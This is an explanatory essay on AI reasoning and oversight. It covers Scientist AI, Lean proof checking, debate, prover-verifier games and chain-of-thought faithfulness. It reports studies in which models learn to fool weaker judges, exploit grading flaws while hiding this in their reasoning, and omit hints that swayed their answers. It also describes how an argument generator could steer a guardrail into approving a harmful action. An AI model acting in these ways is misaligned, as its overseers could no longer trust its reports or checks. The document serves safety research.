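Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that a network judges the parts better than the whole because of its training data. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's pages on countries name the capital, and its pages on cities describe the climate, but a page on a country rarely describes the climate of its capital. A model trained on these pages learns the links from country to capital and from capital to climate well, but has few examples that link the country directly to its capital's climate. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" lets the model use the two links one after the other.

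"Why Think Step by Step?" proves that, for a chain of variables in which training shows only neighbouring pairs, estimating how distant variables relate by going through the variables between them always gives a smaller bias than estimating it directly. Suppose that each variable is yes or no and agrees with the one before it 90 per cent of the time. Variables two links apart then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A network that has never seen those two together has no direct data on how they relate, and in the proof's simplified model it answers 0.5. If it has learned the neighbouring links imperfectly, as 0.8 instead of 0.9, going through the middle variable gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which is still wrong but much closer. The advantage shrinks with distance. Over five links, the true probability is about 0.66 and the chained estimate is only about 0.54.

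Prystawski and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on artificial worlds of 100 variables each. Every training example showed only some of the variables, and the researchers kept 25 strongly related pairs from appearing together. At test time the model estimated one member of such a pair from the other, either directly or by first generating values for variables in between and averaging the estimates over ten samples. The intermediate steps helped only when the training examples had shown variables that were close together in the network of causes. Letting the model choose its own steps worked about as well as giving it the ideal ones. A model that trained on these local examples and reasoned through intermediate steps also needed far less data than one trained on all the variables at once.

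The researchers chose strongly related pairs because, when variables are weakly related, a network can do well by ignoring the clue and giving the overall frequency. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning can fill this kind of gap, but not how often real questions contain one. It also gives a reason for using written steps even when a network has enough layers. The cup-swapping network fails on long lists because one pass has too few layers, whereas a network asked about the French capital may have more than enough layers but never have learned the direct connection.

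### Calculating once or for every question

Summing over every unstated possibility is usually impossible, and a long search at run time is slow. Amortised inference moves most of the work into training, where a network learns to quickly give answers that would otherwise require a slow calculation each time. If a search takes the equivalent of 1,000 forward passes per question and training takes the equivalent of a billion, amortised inference uses less computation in total after about a million questions.

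Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, compare this to a scientist who gets faster at hard questions over two decades of practice, instead of skipping school and working out every answer from scratch. They separate knowledge of how the world works from the ability to answer questions about it, because the two can differ enormously in size. For example, the rules of Go are few and simple, but playing at champion level takes a very large network.

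The trained network is still an approximation, and its errors are larger on some questions than others. Training improves the network in general, while run-time deliberation concentrates computation on the current question. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues would use both, as AlphaGo did.

Limited computation also affects which explanations are useful, because a true latent statement doesn't help a network that can't work out what follows from it. The equations of quantum physics apply to large molecules in principle, but the calculations soon become infeasible, so the rougher theories of chemistry give better predictions for the same amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect their system to favour chemistry in such cases.

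### How the Explainer and the Predictor work together

The 2026 design divides the calculation between two trained parts. For a question that needs more than a direct answer, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The Explainer reads the question and proposes a small set of latent statements. It can also propose an order or a graph showing which statements depend on which.
2. The Predictor gives a probability for the first statement, and the program draws "true" or "false" accordingly.
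3. The Predictor judges each later statement in the light of the draws so far, and the program draws again.
4. The Predictor estimates the probability of the answer, given the question and all the drawn values.
5. The program repeats this, possibly with other sets of statements, and returns the average. It can also return the statements as an explanation.

Suppose a supplier claims in a brochure that a solvent is harmless, and we want to predict whether a worker who spills it on bare skin will need treatment. One of the paper's rules requires the Explainer to include the truth of any claim involved in the question among its statements. So it proposes "the supplier tested the solvent on skin" and "the solvent is harmless to skin". Suppose the Predictor gives the first statement a probability of 0.5, and the second 0.95 if the solvent was tested and 0.7 if it wasn't. It gives the need for treatment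 a probability of 0.02 if the solvent is harmless and 0.6 if it isn't. Over many draws of the two statements, the average probability of needing treatment approaches 0.12, whereas a direct answer that assumed the brochure was correct would have been 0.02.

Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a device for computational efficiency, "not an independent source of truth". All the probabilities come from the Predictor. If the Predictor were perfectly consistent, the Explainer's choice of statements wouldn't affect the answer, apart from sampling noise. A real Predictor isn't perfectly consistent, so the choice can change the answer, which leaves open whether a bad argument could make the prediction worse.

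During training, the Explainer also proposes statements that would help explain the data. The probabilities the Predictor gives these statements affect how well it accounts for what it has observed, so the Predictor can learn about facts that nobody observed directly. Bengio and colleagues want training to remove inconsistencies, which would include a gap like the one between 0.60 and 0.875. Successfully correcting such a gap would improve the next direct answer without any deliberation.

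### Rewarding useful explanations

The 2025 proposal to reward short explanations that reduce uncertainty has no formula, but the lemma shows why the details matter. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The lemma would score well on this measure because the direct estimate of 0.60 has an entropy of 0.97 bits and the deliberate estimate of 0.875 has 0.54. It would score just as well in the case where the right answer was 0.47. An explanation that led to 0.47 would score worse than no explanation, because 0.47 is closer to an even chance than 0.60 is. Used alone, this measure rewards confidence whether or not it is justified. Also requiring the statements in an explanation to be jointly probable would help only as far as the network's own probabilities are sound.

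The experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite as similar avoids this by training on questions with known answers. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treat written reasoning Z as a latent variable between a question X and an answer Y. They want to sample reasoning from

P(Z|X,Y) = P(XZY) / Σ P(XZ′Y),

where P is the probability that a language model gives to the whole text and the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning Z′. This favours reasoning that is plausible in itself and also leads to the right answer. Scoring one piece of reasoning is easy, but nobody can sum over all of them, so they trained a network to produce good samples directly. This is amortised inference applied to the reasoning itself.

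The training used a GFlowNet objective because ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few high-scoring kinds of reasoning. When asked for random whole numbers up to 100, the model trained with GFlowNet came very close to an even spread. A version trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, produced valid numbers but still produced some much more often than others.

The main tests used GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. In one, the model classified sentences about films as subjective or objective. The trained network wrote ten explanations for each sentence, the model gave an answer after each explanation, and the majority answer counted. With 10 labelled training examples, this method was right 71.4 per cent of the time, and 75.2 per cent after a further round of ordinary training. A model trained on the same examples to answer directly was right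 64.3 per cent of the time. With 20 examples, the new method scored 81.1 per cent and the directly trained model 69.1, but with 50 the scores were 87.7 and 89.7. The directly trained model used neither explanations nor a vote, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

In the other test, the models added and subtracted whole numbers with a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time, so they had to plan the steps. Training included 50 problems with worked solutions and 1,000 with only the answers, and all of these problems had three or four numbers.

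| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Training on worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

All four methods could write steps and use the calculator, so the table compares ways of learning to reason, not reasoning with direct answers. PPO found texts that scored highly but didn't use the calculator correctly. The GFlowNet version did better than the others on problems longer than those it had trained on, but still got most of them wrong. Hu and colleagues add that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, and doesn't address miscalibration. That is a large gap for a system meant to produce reliable probabilities.

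*Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes a more recent method with a similar preference for short explanations. The method looks for points in a model's reasoning where the text so far already supports the answer, generates shorter continuations that are still correct, and trains the model to prefer them. It also depends on knowing which answers are correct.

### Voting instead of averaging

A majority vote, such as the one among Hu and colleagues' ten explanations, is simpler than averaging probabilities. It improves accuracy when independent attempts are usually right and reduces it when they are usually wrong, and more attempts strengthen both effects. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, going from five attempts to 25 raises the majority's accuracy from 68% to about 85%. If each has a 40% chance, the same increase lowers it from 32% to about 15%.

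You can't tell from a model's average accuracy on a test which of these will happen. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 40 per cent of the time on the rest, for an average of 60 per cent. Taking the majority answer from five attempts raises accuracy to 94 per cent on the easier half and lowers it to 32 per cent on the harder half, so the average rises to only 63 per cent. Voting has no effect if the model makes the same mistake on every attempt.

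Voting also discards the probability of each answer. Suppose an action has a 0.3 probability of doing harm, and each of 25 attempts has the same probability of reporting harm. The majority will report no harm about 98 per cent of the time. That suits a user who wants only the likelier answer, but a system meant to block any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm needs the probability itself. It could estimate this from the share of attempts that reported harm or, better, by averaging the probability of harm that each attempt gives.

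### The case for accuracy in the 2026 paper

More time does not guarantee that deliberation will improve a probability. For it to do so, the Explainer has to find statements relevant to the question, and the Predictor has to judge those statements and what follows from them better than it judges the question itself. The samples also have to include the cases that matter, and their errors must not all be in the same direction.

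Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that their Predictor will be accurate, but they report no experiment. They assume that, as training increases, the Predictor's answers approach the Bayesian posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions people ask it. From this they prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. In one version, a failure means assigning a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. Every such failure is an error of more than 0.05, and the assumption already makes errors of that size vanishingly rare, so the proof is short. The proof concerns computation used in training and gives no rate at which accuracy should improve as the Explainer proposes more statements at run time.

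Bengio and colleagues would allow for the remaining error with a margin. If the Predictor's estimates were known to be within 0.004 of the posterior, a system with a harm limit of 0.01 could approve an action only when the estimate was below 0.006. This works for questions on which the bound holds, but the guarantee allows exceptions as long as they are rare among the questions people ask. An attacker would search for those exceptions, and the proof does not cover hostile queries.

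## Explanations, arguments and proofs, and what each can guarantee

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal lists explanations, arguments and proofs together, but each has to be checked differently. A program can check a formal proof. A person or another model has to judge an argument, and may judge it wrongly. We test an explanation by how well it accounts for the evidence compared with other explanations.

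Suppose the owners of an online shop want to know whether their checkout program could ever charge a negative total. The program subtracts a coupon's value from the price. If the coupon is worth more than the price, the program first lowers the coupon's value to match the price.

A proof starts from an exact description of the program. For a price p and a coupon c, the program charges p − min(c, p), where min(c, p) is the smaller of the two. Since min(c, p) can't be more than p, the total can't be below zero. The proof covers every price and coupon, including those no customer has used yet.

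An argument has to convince somebody, such as the shop's chief engineer. Someone defending the program might point out that it subtracts in only one place, that the cap protects that line, and that two colleagues have reviewed it. An opponent might answer that customers can use two coupons and the program caps each one separately. With a price of $10 and two coupons of $8, the program accepts both coupons and the total is −$6. The engineer will reach the right verdict only if someone raises this point and the engineer understands it.

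An explanation starts from the record of past orders. None of the last 10,000 had a negative total, even though the coupon was worth more than the goods in 20 of them. A working cap explains this, but luck without a cap does not. However, a cap that fails when an order uses two coupons would explain the record equally well if nobody has used two so far. If the engineer thought a fully working cap was nine times as likely as this faulty one before looking at the orders, they should still think so afterwards.

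The two coupons also affect the proof, which assumed only one. Its conclusion is still true of the formula, but the formula doesn't describe the shop.

### What the proof checker Lean verifies

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that dates from 2013. A user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof against fixed logical rules. The kernel is the part that people have to trust. Subramanian (2026, in *Lean*) explains in notes on an MIT lecture that the proofs it checks can come from an untrusted source. A careless student or a hostile AI could have written them. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026, in *Lean*), says in a talk that users can also export a proof and check it with a separate program.

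This is useful even to mathematicians who don't use AI, because no one can personally verify every result they rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck".

Lean doesn't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero in Lean, so 5 − 8 is 0. If someone represents the shop's prices as natural numbers, Lean will accept a one-line proof that p − c is never negative, even without a cap. The statement is true, but the shop doesn't subtract that way. With integers, 5 − 8 is −3, so the statement is false and no proof will pass. A proof can also depend on an extra assumption that its author added as an axiom. Lean will list a proof's axioms on request, but a person has to read that list, the statement and its definitions, which are usually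 much shorter than the proof.

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 contained a sign error, which is a kind of error that Lean can catch. The release consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an internal model, and OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of the error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

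The kernel rejects any step that depends on a wrong sign, so a checked proof can't contain a sign error in its reasoning. The formal statement and the English text around it could still have the wrong sign. The other 400 or so manuscripts are arguments in the sense used here, however mathematical they look, because a reader has to judge them. OpenAI withdrew only three, but that is weak evidence about the rest, since nobody can referee 400 papers in a day.

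Few of the questions people would ask Scientist AI have a formal statement. If someone has precisely described a program and its folder, Lean can check a proof that the program never writes outside that folder, but it can't check that running the program will do no harm. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose including proven statements in the training data as facts, and claims from ordinary articles only as things their authors wrote. They also want the Explainer to propose proof sketches, which are arguments because the Predictor evaluates them rather than a proof checker.

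### Debate before a weaker judge

When an argument can't be checked formally, a person or a model has to judge it, and the system that made it may know far more about the subject than the judge does. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping the judge with a second, equally capable system. Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and the debaters learn by playing against copies of themselves. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

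One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below a trillion. The judge can't count them, but can ask for separate figures for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debater then has to split that half, and so on. After about 40 splits, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of figures adds up and then test that number.

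Irving and colleagues prove a general result for a judge that is a fast program H. With a single system and no opponent, H can settle questions of the form

∃x H(q, x),

meaning "is there an x that passes the check for question q?" These make up the class NP. With an opponent, the form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

meaning "is there an x that passes whatever reply y the opponent gives?" If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake.

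The only experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that saw a few pixels of each image. With six pixels, it identified 59.4 per cent of digits when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9 per cent when they were chosen by two debaters, one of whom argued for a wrong digit. The debaters could not show false pixels, so the judge had to interpret the evidence but not check whether it was true.

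Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training. They note that a trained system could answer without debating, but it could also simulate a debate at run time to strengthen its answer, which would be a form of deliberation.

Refuting a lie can be at least as hard as telling one. Suppose a debater supports a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. An honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false and still have only one chance in 1,000 of pointing to the flawed step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses the problem by having one side propose the steps while the other only gives a probability for each, so the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. This division of labour is similar to the one between the Explainer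 and the Predictor. The paper's guarantee also assumes that small errors in those probabilities don't change the verdict.

### Experiments with people and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct a mistaken belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a little-known scientific or technical development, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, in three turns each of at most 100 words. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. When they instead questioned a single model that argued for one side, their accuracy barely changed, going from 51 to 49 per cent. Debate was clearly better than a lone advocate, but guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6 per cent is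 still a poor basis for an important decision. A weighted vote of several people raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, though that drop might be chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. On panels without diversity, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one, while the opposite was true on diverse panels.

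Human judges are also vulnerable to rhetorical tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to bias how people read the rest. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average rhetorical trick probably has a smaller effect. No trick had a statistically significant effect by itself.

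*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming or logic puzzle, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compares this with letting the strong model defend its solution without a critic. The gains in the table are in points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

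| Debaters | Judge | Puzzles the debater solves alone | Puzzles the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

According to Elasky and colleagues, the gain depended on whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could, and whether the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Where both held, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. The debater's lead in solving puzzles doesn't explain the pattern, since a lead of 13 points brought no gain in the second row and one of 8.5 points brought a large gain in the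 first. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues' explanation rests on only five pairs of models, so it is more a plausible hypothesis than a rule.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Prover-verifier training tries to make the argument itself easier to check, whereas debate gives the judge help from an opponent. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. It earned reward in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller model, the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier learned from problems with known answers, and the researchers retrained it from scratch in each round on a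 mixture that included sneaky solutions from previous rounds.

The method is meant to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the kind considered. Neural networks can achieve either property only approximately.

A prover trained only to get answers right solved the most problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than that prover but many more than the untrained model, and its solutions stayed as easy to judge as the untrained model's. Kirchner and colleagues call the gap in problems solved between the two trained provers the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax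 with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding this gap by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that the verifier can check.

The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack it, and after the first round, none learned within the allowed 8,000 training steps to beat a verifier built with a hundredth of the prover's computation. A verifier with a thousandth of the computation could still be beaten until the fourth round. The method worked badly with a verifier ten times smaller still. It also worked badly when the verifier was as large as the prover, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

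### Can the generator of arguments be untrusted?

LawZero's March 2026 essay describes Scientist AI as part of this tradition. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator of probabilities has to be neutral, not the generator of arguments. They cite the theory of proof systems, in which a limited but reliable verifier can benefit from a powerful prover's advice without trusting it. They also compare the estimator to a court that impartially weighs charges someone else has brought.

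If Lean checked the proofs, they would be right, because Lean's kernel is sound. It will reject every false proof, even if an untrusted model submits a million of them. Neutrality is a weaker property than soundness, since a neutral estimator can still be wrong about some arguments.

If the generator searches through many arguments, it will tend to find bad ones that the estimator wrongly accepts. Suppose the estimator wrongly accepts one bad argument in 1,000, and its errors on different arguments are independent. If the generator tries 1,000 bad arguments and keeps whichever scores best, the estimator will accept at least one about 63 per cent of the time. With 5,000, the figure is over 99 per cent. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because any procedure that keeps the highest-scoring arguments has the same effect.

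It doesn't even have to write anything false. Suppose an action has a 0.05 probability of causing harm and the limit for approval is 0.01. The generator chooses which statement the estimator should consider first. For most statements, averaging over "true" and "false" gives about 0.05, as it should. But for one of them, the estimator gives a 0.9 probability that it is true, a 0.002 probability of harm if it is, and 0.05 if it isn't. The average is

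0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0068,

so the system approves the action. The estimator was neutral throughout. It made one mistake, and the generator's choice of statement made that mistake decisive.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) observed this kind of search during training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They rewarded a model for mathematics solutions that a weaker model judged to be correct. The judge's training had ended, so it couldn't adapt. As training went on, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

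They then added a critic that earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when the rewards came from the known answers. But in early runs the critic also learned to exploit the judge. It wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge tended to favour, and soon won on almost every problem. A word limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept out some useful criticism. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way.

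The simplest reply from defenders of the untrusted generator is to draw arguments at random and average the results, as the 2026 design does, instead of keeping the best one. If one argument in 1,000 fools the estimator completely, it can move an average over 1,000 arguments by at most 0.001. This works as long as such arguments stay rare in the generator's output. But training could make them common if it rewards the generator for arguments that leave the estimator more confident, as the 2025 proposal suggests.

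Bengio and colleagues reply that a plausible but unsound rationale must make the Predictor's probabilities inconsistent with each other, and that training penalizes inconsistency. In the example above, the Predictor might answer 0.05 when asked directly and 0.0068 through the chosen statement. Training that came across this conflict could correct it. But deliberation helps only where the Predictor is still inconsistent, so arguments can mislead it on the same questions where they can improve its answer.

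They also argue that serious harm would take many wrong judgments that fit together, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 100 errors for each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1 in 100 and they were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Finding such a pattern would take a search guided by feedback on how close it was getting, and the Predictor's training provides none. But an AI agent that submits plans to the guardrail gets such feedback every time the guardrail accepts or rejects one. The 2026 paper's guarantees don't cover hostile queries. In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that developers would also have to design the agents so that they don't exploit adversarial attacks on the guardrail.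 He mentioned having plans for this but didn't describe them.

The remaining replies strengthen the judge. Developers can retrain it on arguments that fooled it, as Kirchner and colleagues did, or give it a critic. They can also limit how many arguments the generator may try on one question. These measures make a successful search harder but don't rule it out, and retraining needs known answers, which are scarce for questions about harm. So neutrality alone doesn't make an untrusted generator safe. The estimator also has to withstand the arguments that the generator can find, and the only way to test this is to try to break it.

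### Explanations that help and explanations that report

An explanation can help a system reach a better answer and can also tell a reader how the system reached it, but it may do only the first. Suppose a model reviews the shop's checkout program and writes that the total can't be negative because of the cap. This may be a good reason, and it may even have helped the model. But if the model would have given the opposite answer without a comment in the code saying "tested, works fine", its explanation has left out the deciding factor, which was the comment.

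Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reports the real causes of the answer. Faithfulness differs from the legibility that Kirchner and colleagues trained for, because a reader can check a legible solution without knowing how the model found it. To test faithfulness, researchers add something to the question that could sway the model, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions the addition.

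Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning task. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples in which the right option was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. When the prompt was biased toward a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

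The other explanations gave different reasons. One task asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Normally the model explained that the eighteen is the 18-yard box and answered yes. When it had first been shown examples whose correct answer was always (A), and "implausible" was option (A), it wrote that the phrase was probably from another sport. The model could state the relevant fact, but it gave a different explanation that supported the answer it was going to give.

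Those models had no special training in reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated the test with two models that had such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, asking each question with and without a hint. The hint might be a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, or a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. They counted only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, because the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. For the hints that would be improper to use, the figures were 20 and 29 per cent.

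Claude's reasoning was longer when it left out the hint (about 2,060 tokens on average) than when it mentioned it (1,440), so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training on correct answers made Claude's reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where it could earn full reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It learned to do so on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2 per cent of the time.

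Both models date from early 2025. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the model needs the steps to get the answer, as when it tracks a long series of cup swaps. Even then, the written steps may omit work that the model does without writing, and they show only the causes of the answer that acted through the text.

Developers could also make reasoning less faithful by accident. Suppose they penalize a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them, and the second may be easier to learn. Someone who read only the reasoning might then conclude that the model had become more honest in its work, even if it took as many shortcuts as before.

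An ordinary reasoning model can write one thing and base its answer on another. Scientist AI would have a partial safeguard against this, because the program computes the answer from the statements in the explanation. The 0.12 probability that a worker will need treatment, for example, comes from the probabilities that the supplier tested the solvent and that it is harmless. But those individual probabilities still come from forward passes that nobody can read, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could contain beliefs that never appear in any statement. A reader of the explanation would learn why the answer was 0.12, but not why the Predictor gave a probability of 0.5 that the supplier had tested the solvent.

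## Where longer reasoning has helped predictions and where it has not

To measure what longer reasoning contributes, researchers have to ask the same model the same questions and change only how long it reasons. Comparing a model's long answers with its short ones can mislead if the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model writes about 1,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90 per cent right, and about 10,000 on each hard question and gets 40 per cent right. Its long answers are far less accurate than its short ones, even if the extra reasoning helped on every hard question. Few experiments fully isolate the effect of reasoning length. For example, an agent that can search the news often runs more searches at a higher effort setting, so it may do better because it found more evidence.

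### Mathematics and programming

Extra reasoning has its best record in mathematics and programming. Sun, Kwon and colleagues found that models usually solved more of these tasks at higher effort, though they failed some that they had solved at lower effort. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report that models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic questions when they reasoned for longer.

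Written reasoning gets less reliable as problems get longer, though. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to add up n numbers, check whether n brackets were properly nested, decide whether a string of n zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones, or find the number at a given position in a list of n. The researchers varied n from 2 to 500 and made 100 random problems of each kind at each size. A short program can solve each kind of problem, so the models had no need to guess.

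The success rate fell roughly exponentially with the size of the problem:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν).

Here p₀ is the success rate extrapolated to problems of size zero, and p∞ is the rate for very large problems, which might be one half if the model is guessing between yes and no. ν shows how quickly performance declines. For addition, it was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If p₀ were 1 and p∞ were 0, the smallest model would add up 100 numbers correctly about 2 per cent of the time, and the largest about 76 per cent. At 500 numbers, even the largest would succeed only 25 per cent of the time. Doubling a model's parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so larger models could handle longer problems, but with diminishing returns.

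Among correct answers, output length grew as A × n^α, where n is the problem's size. If α is 1.5, for example, doubling the problem's size makes the output about 2.8 times as long. Larger models were right more often but were not more concise, since neither A nor α changed systematically with model size.

Laber and colleagues varied the problems but not the reasoning effort, so their experiment shows where written reasoning breaks down without measuring how much it helps. The models they used descend from an early reasoning model, and current models can probably handle much longer sums.

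We would expect an exponential decline if every step has the same small chance of a mistake that the model never repairs. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which a model that gets one question right 80 per cent of the time and an independent one right 70 per cent of the time gets both right 56 per cent of the time. If mistakes work this way, the largest model in the addition test made an unrepaired mistake about once in 364 numbers and the smallest about once in 27. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the same idea as a starting hypothesis for a set of harder problems, but adds that many of them depend more on finding one good mathematical shortcut than on completing a long series of correct steps.

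Extra reasoning can slow the decline if the model uses it to catch mistakes. If a model makes a mistake at one step in 100, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the answer, it will complete 100 steps successfully about 37 per cent of the time. If it checks its work and fixes nine mistakes in ten, the rate of uncorrected mistakes drops to one in 1,000 steps and it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. A program can also take over the steps that the model gets wrong. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), several models that used written reasoning scored close to zero on problems with many operations. Their accuracy fell less as problems got harder when they wrote the problems in a symbolic form that a computer could execute.

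But a model can write the words that go with checking without gaining much from it. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, examined 6,023 responses from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that wrong answers contained twice as many words like "wait", "hmm" and "however" as right ones. Hard questions could lead to both more of these words and more mistakes, so the researchers also made the model much less likely to write them. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, barely changed, while its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. When they inserted a single "wait" into responses that had none, the model became about 100 times as likely to write another within the next 20 tokens. This was a very small model, and a larger one might do something more useful after writing "wait".

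### Forecasts of real events

Nobody can check a forecast of an election by going back over the steps, and the answer isn't hidden in the question. Researchers have to wait for the result, or ask about events that happened after the model's training data ends. They usually score the forecasts with the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they actually believe. However, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a forecaster who is good at separating likely events from unlikely ones can score well and still be overconfident.

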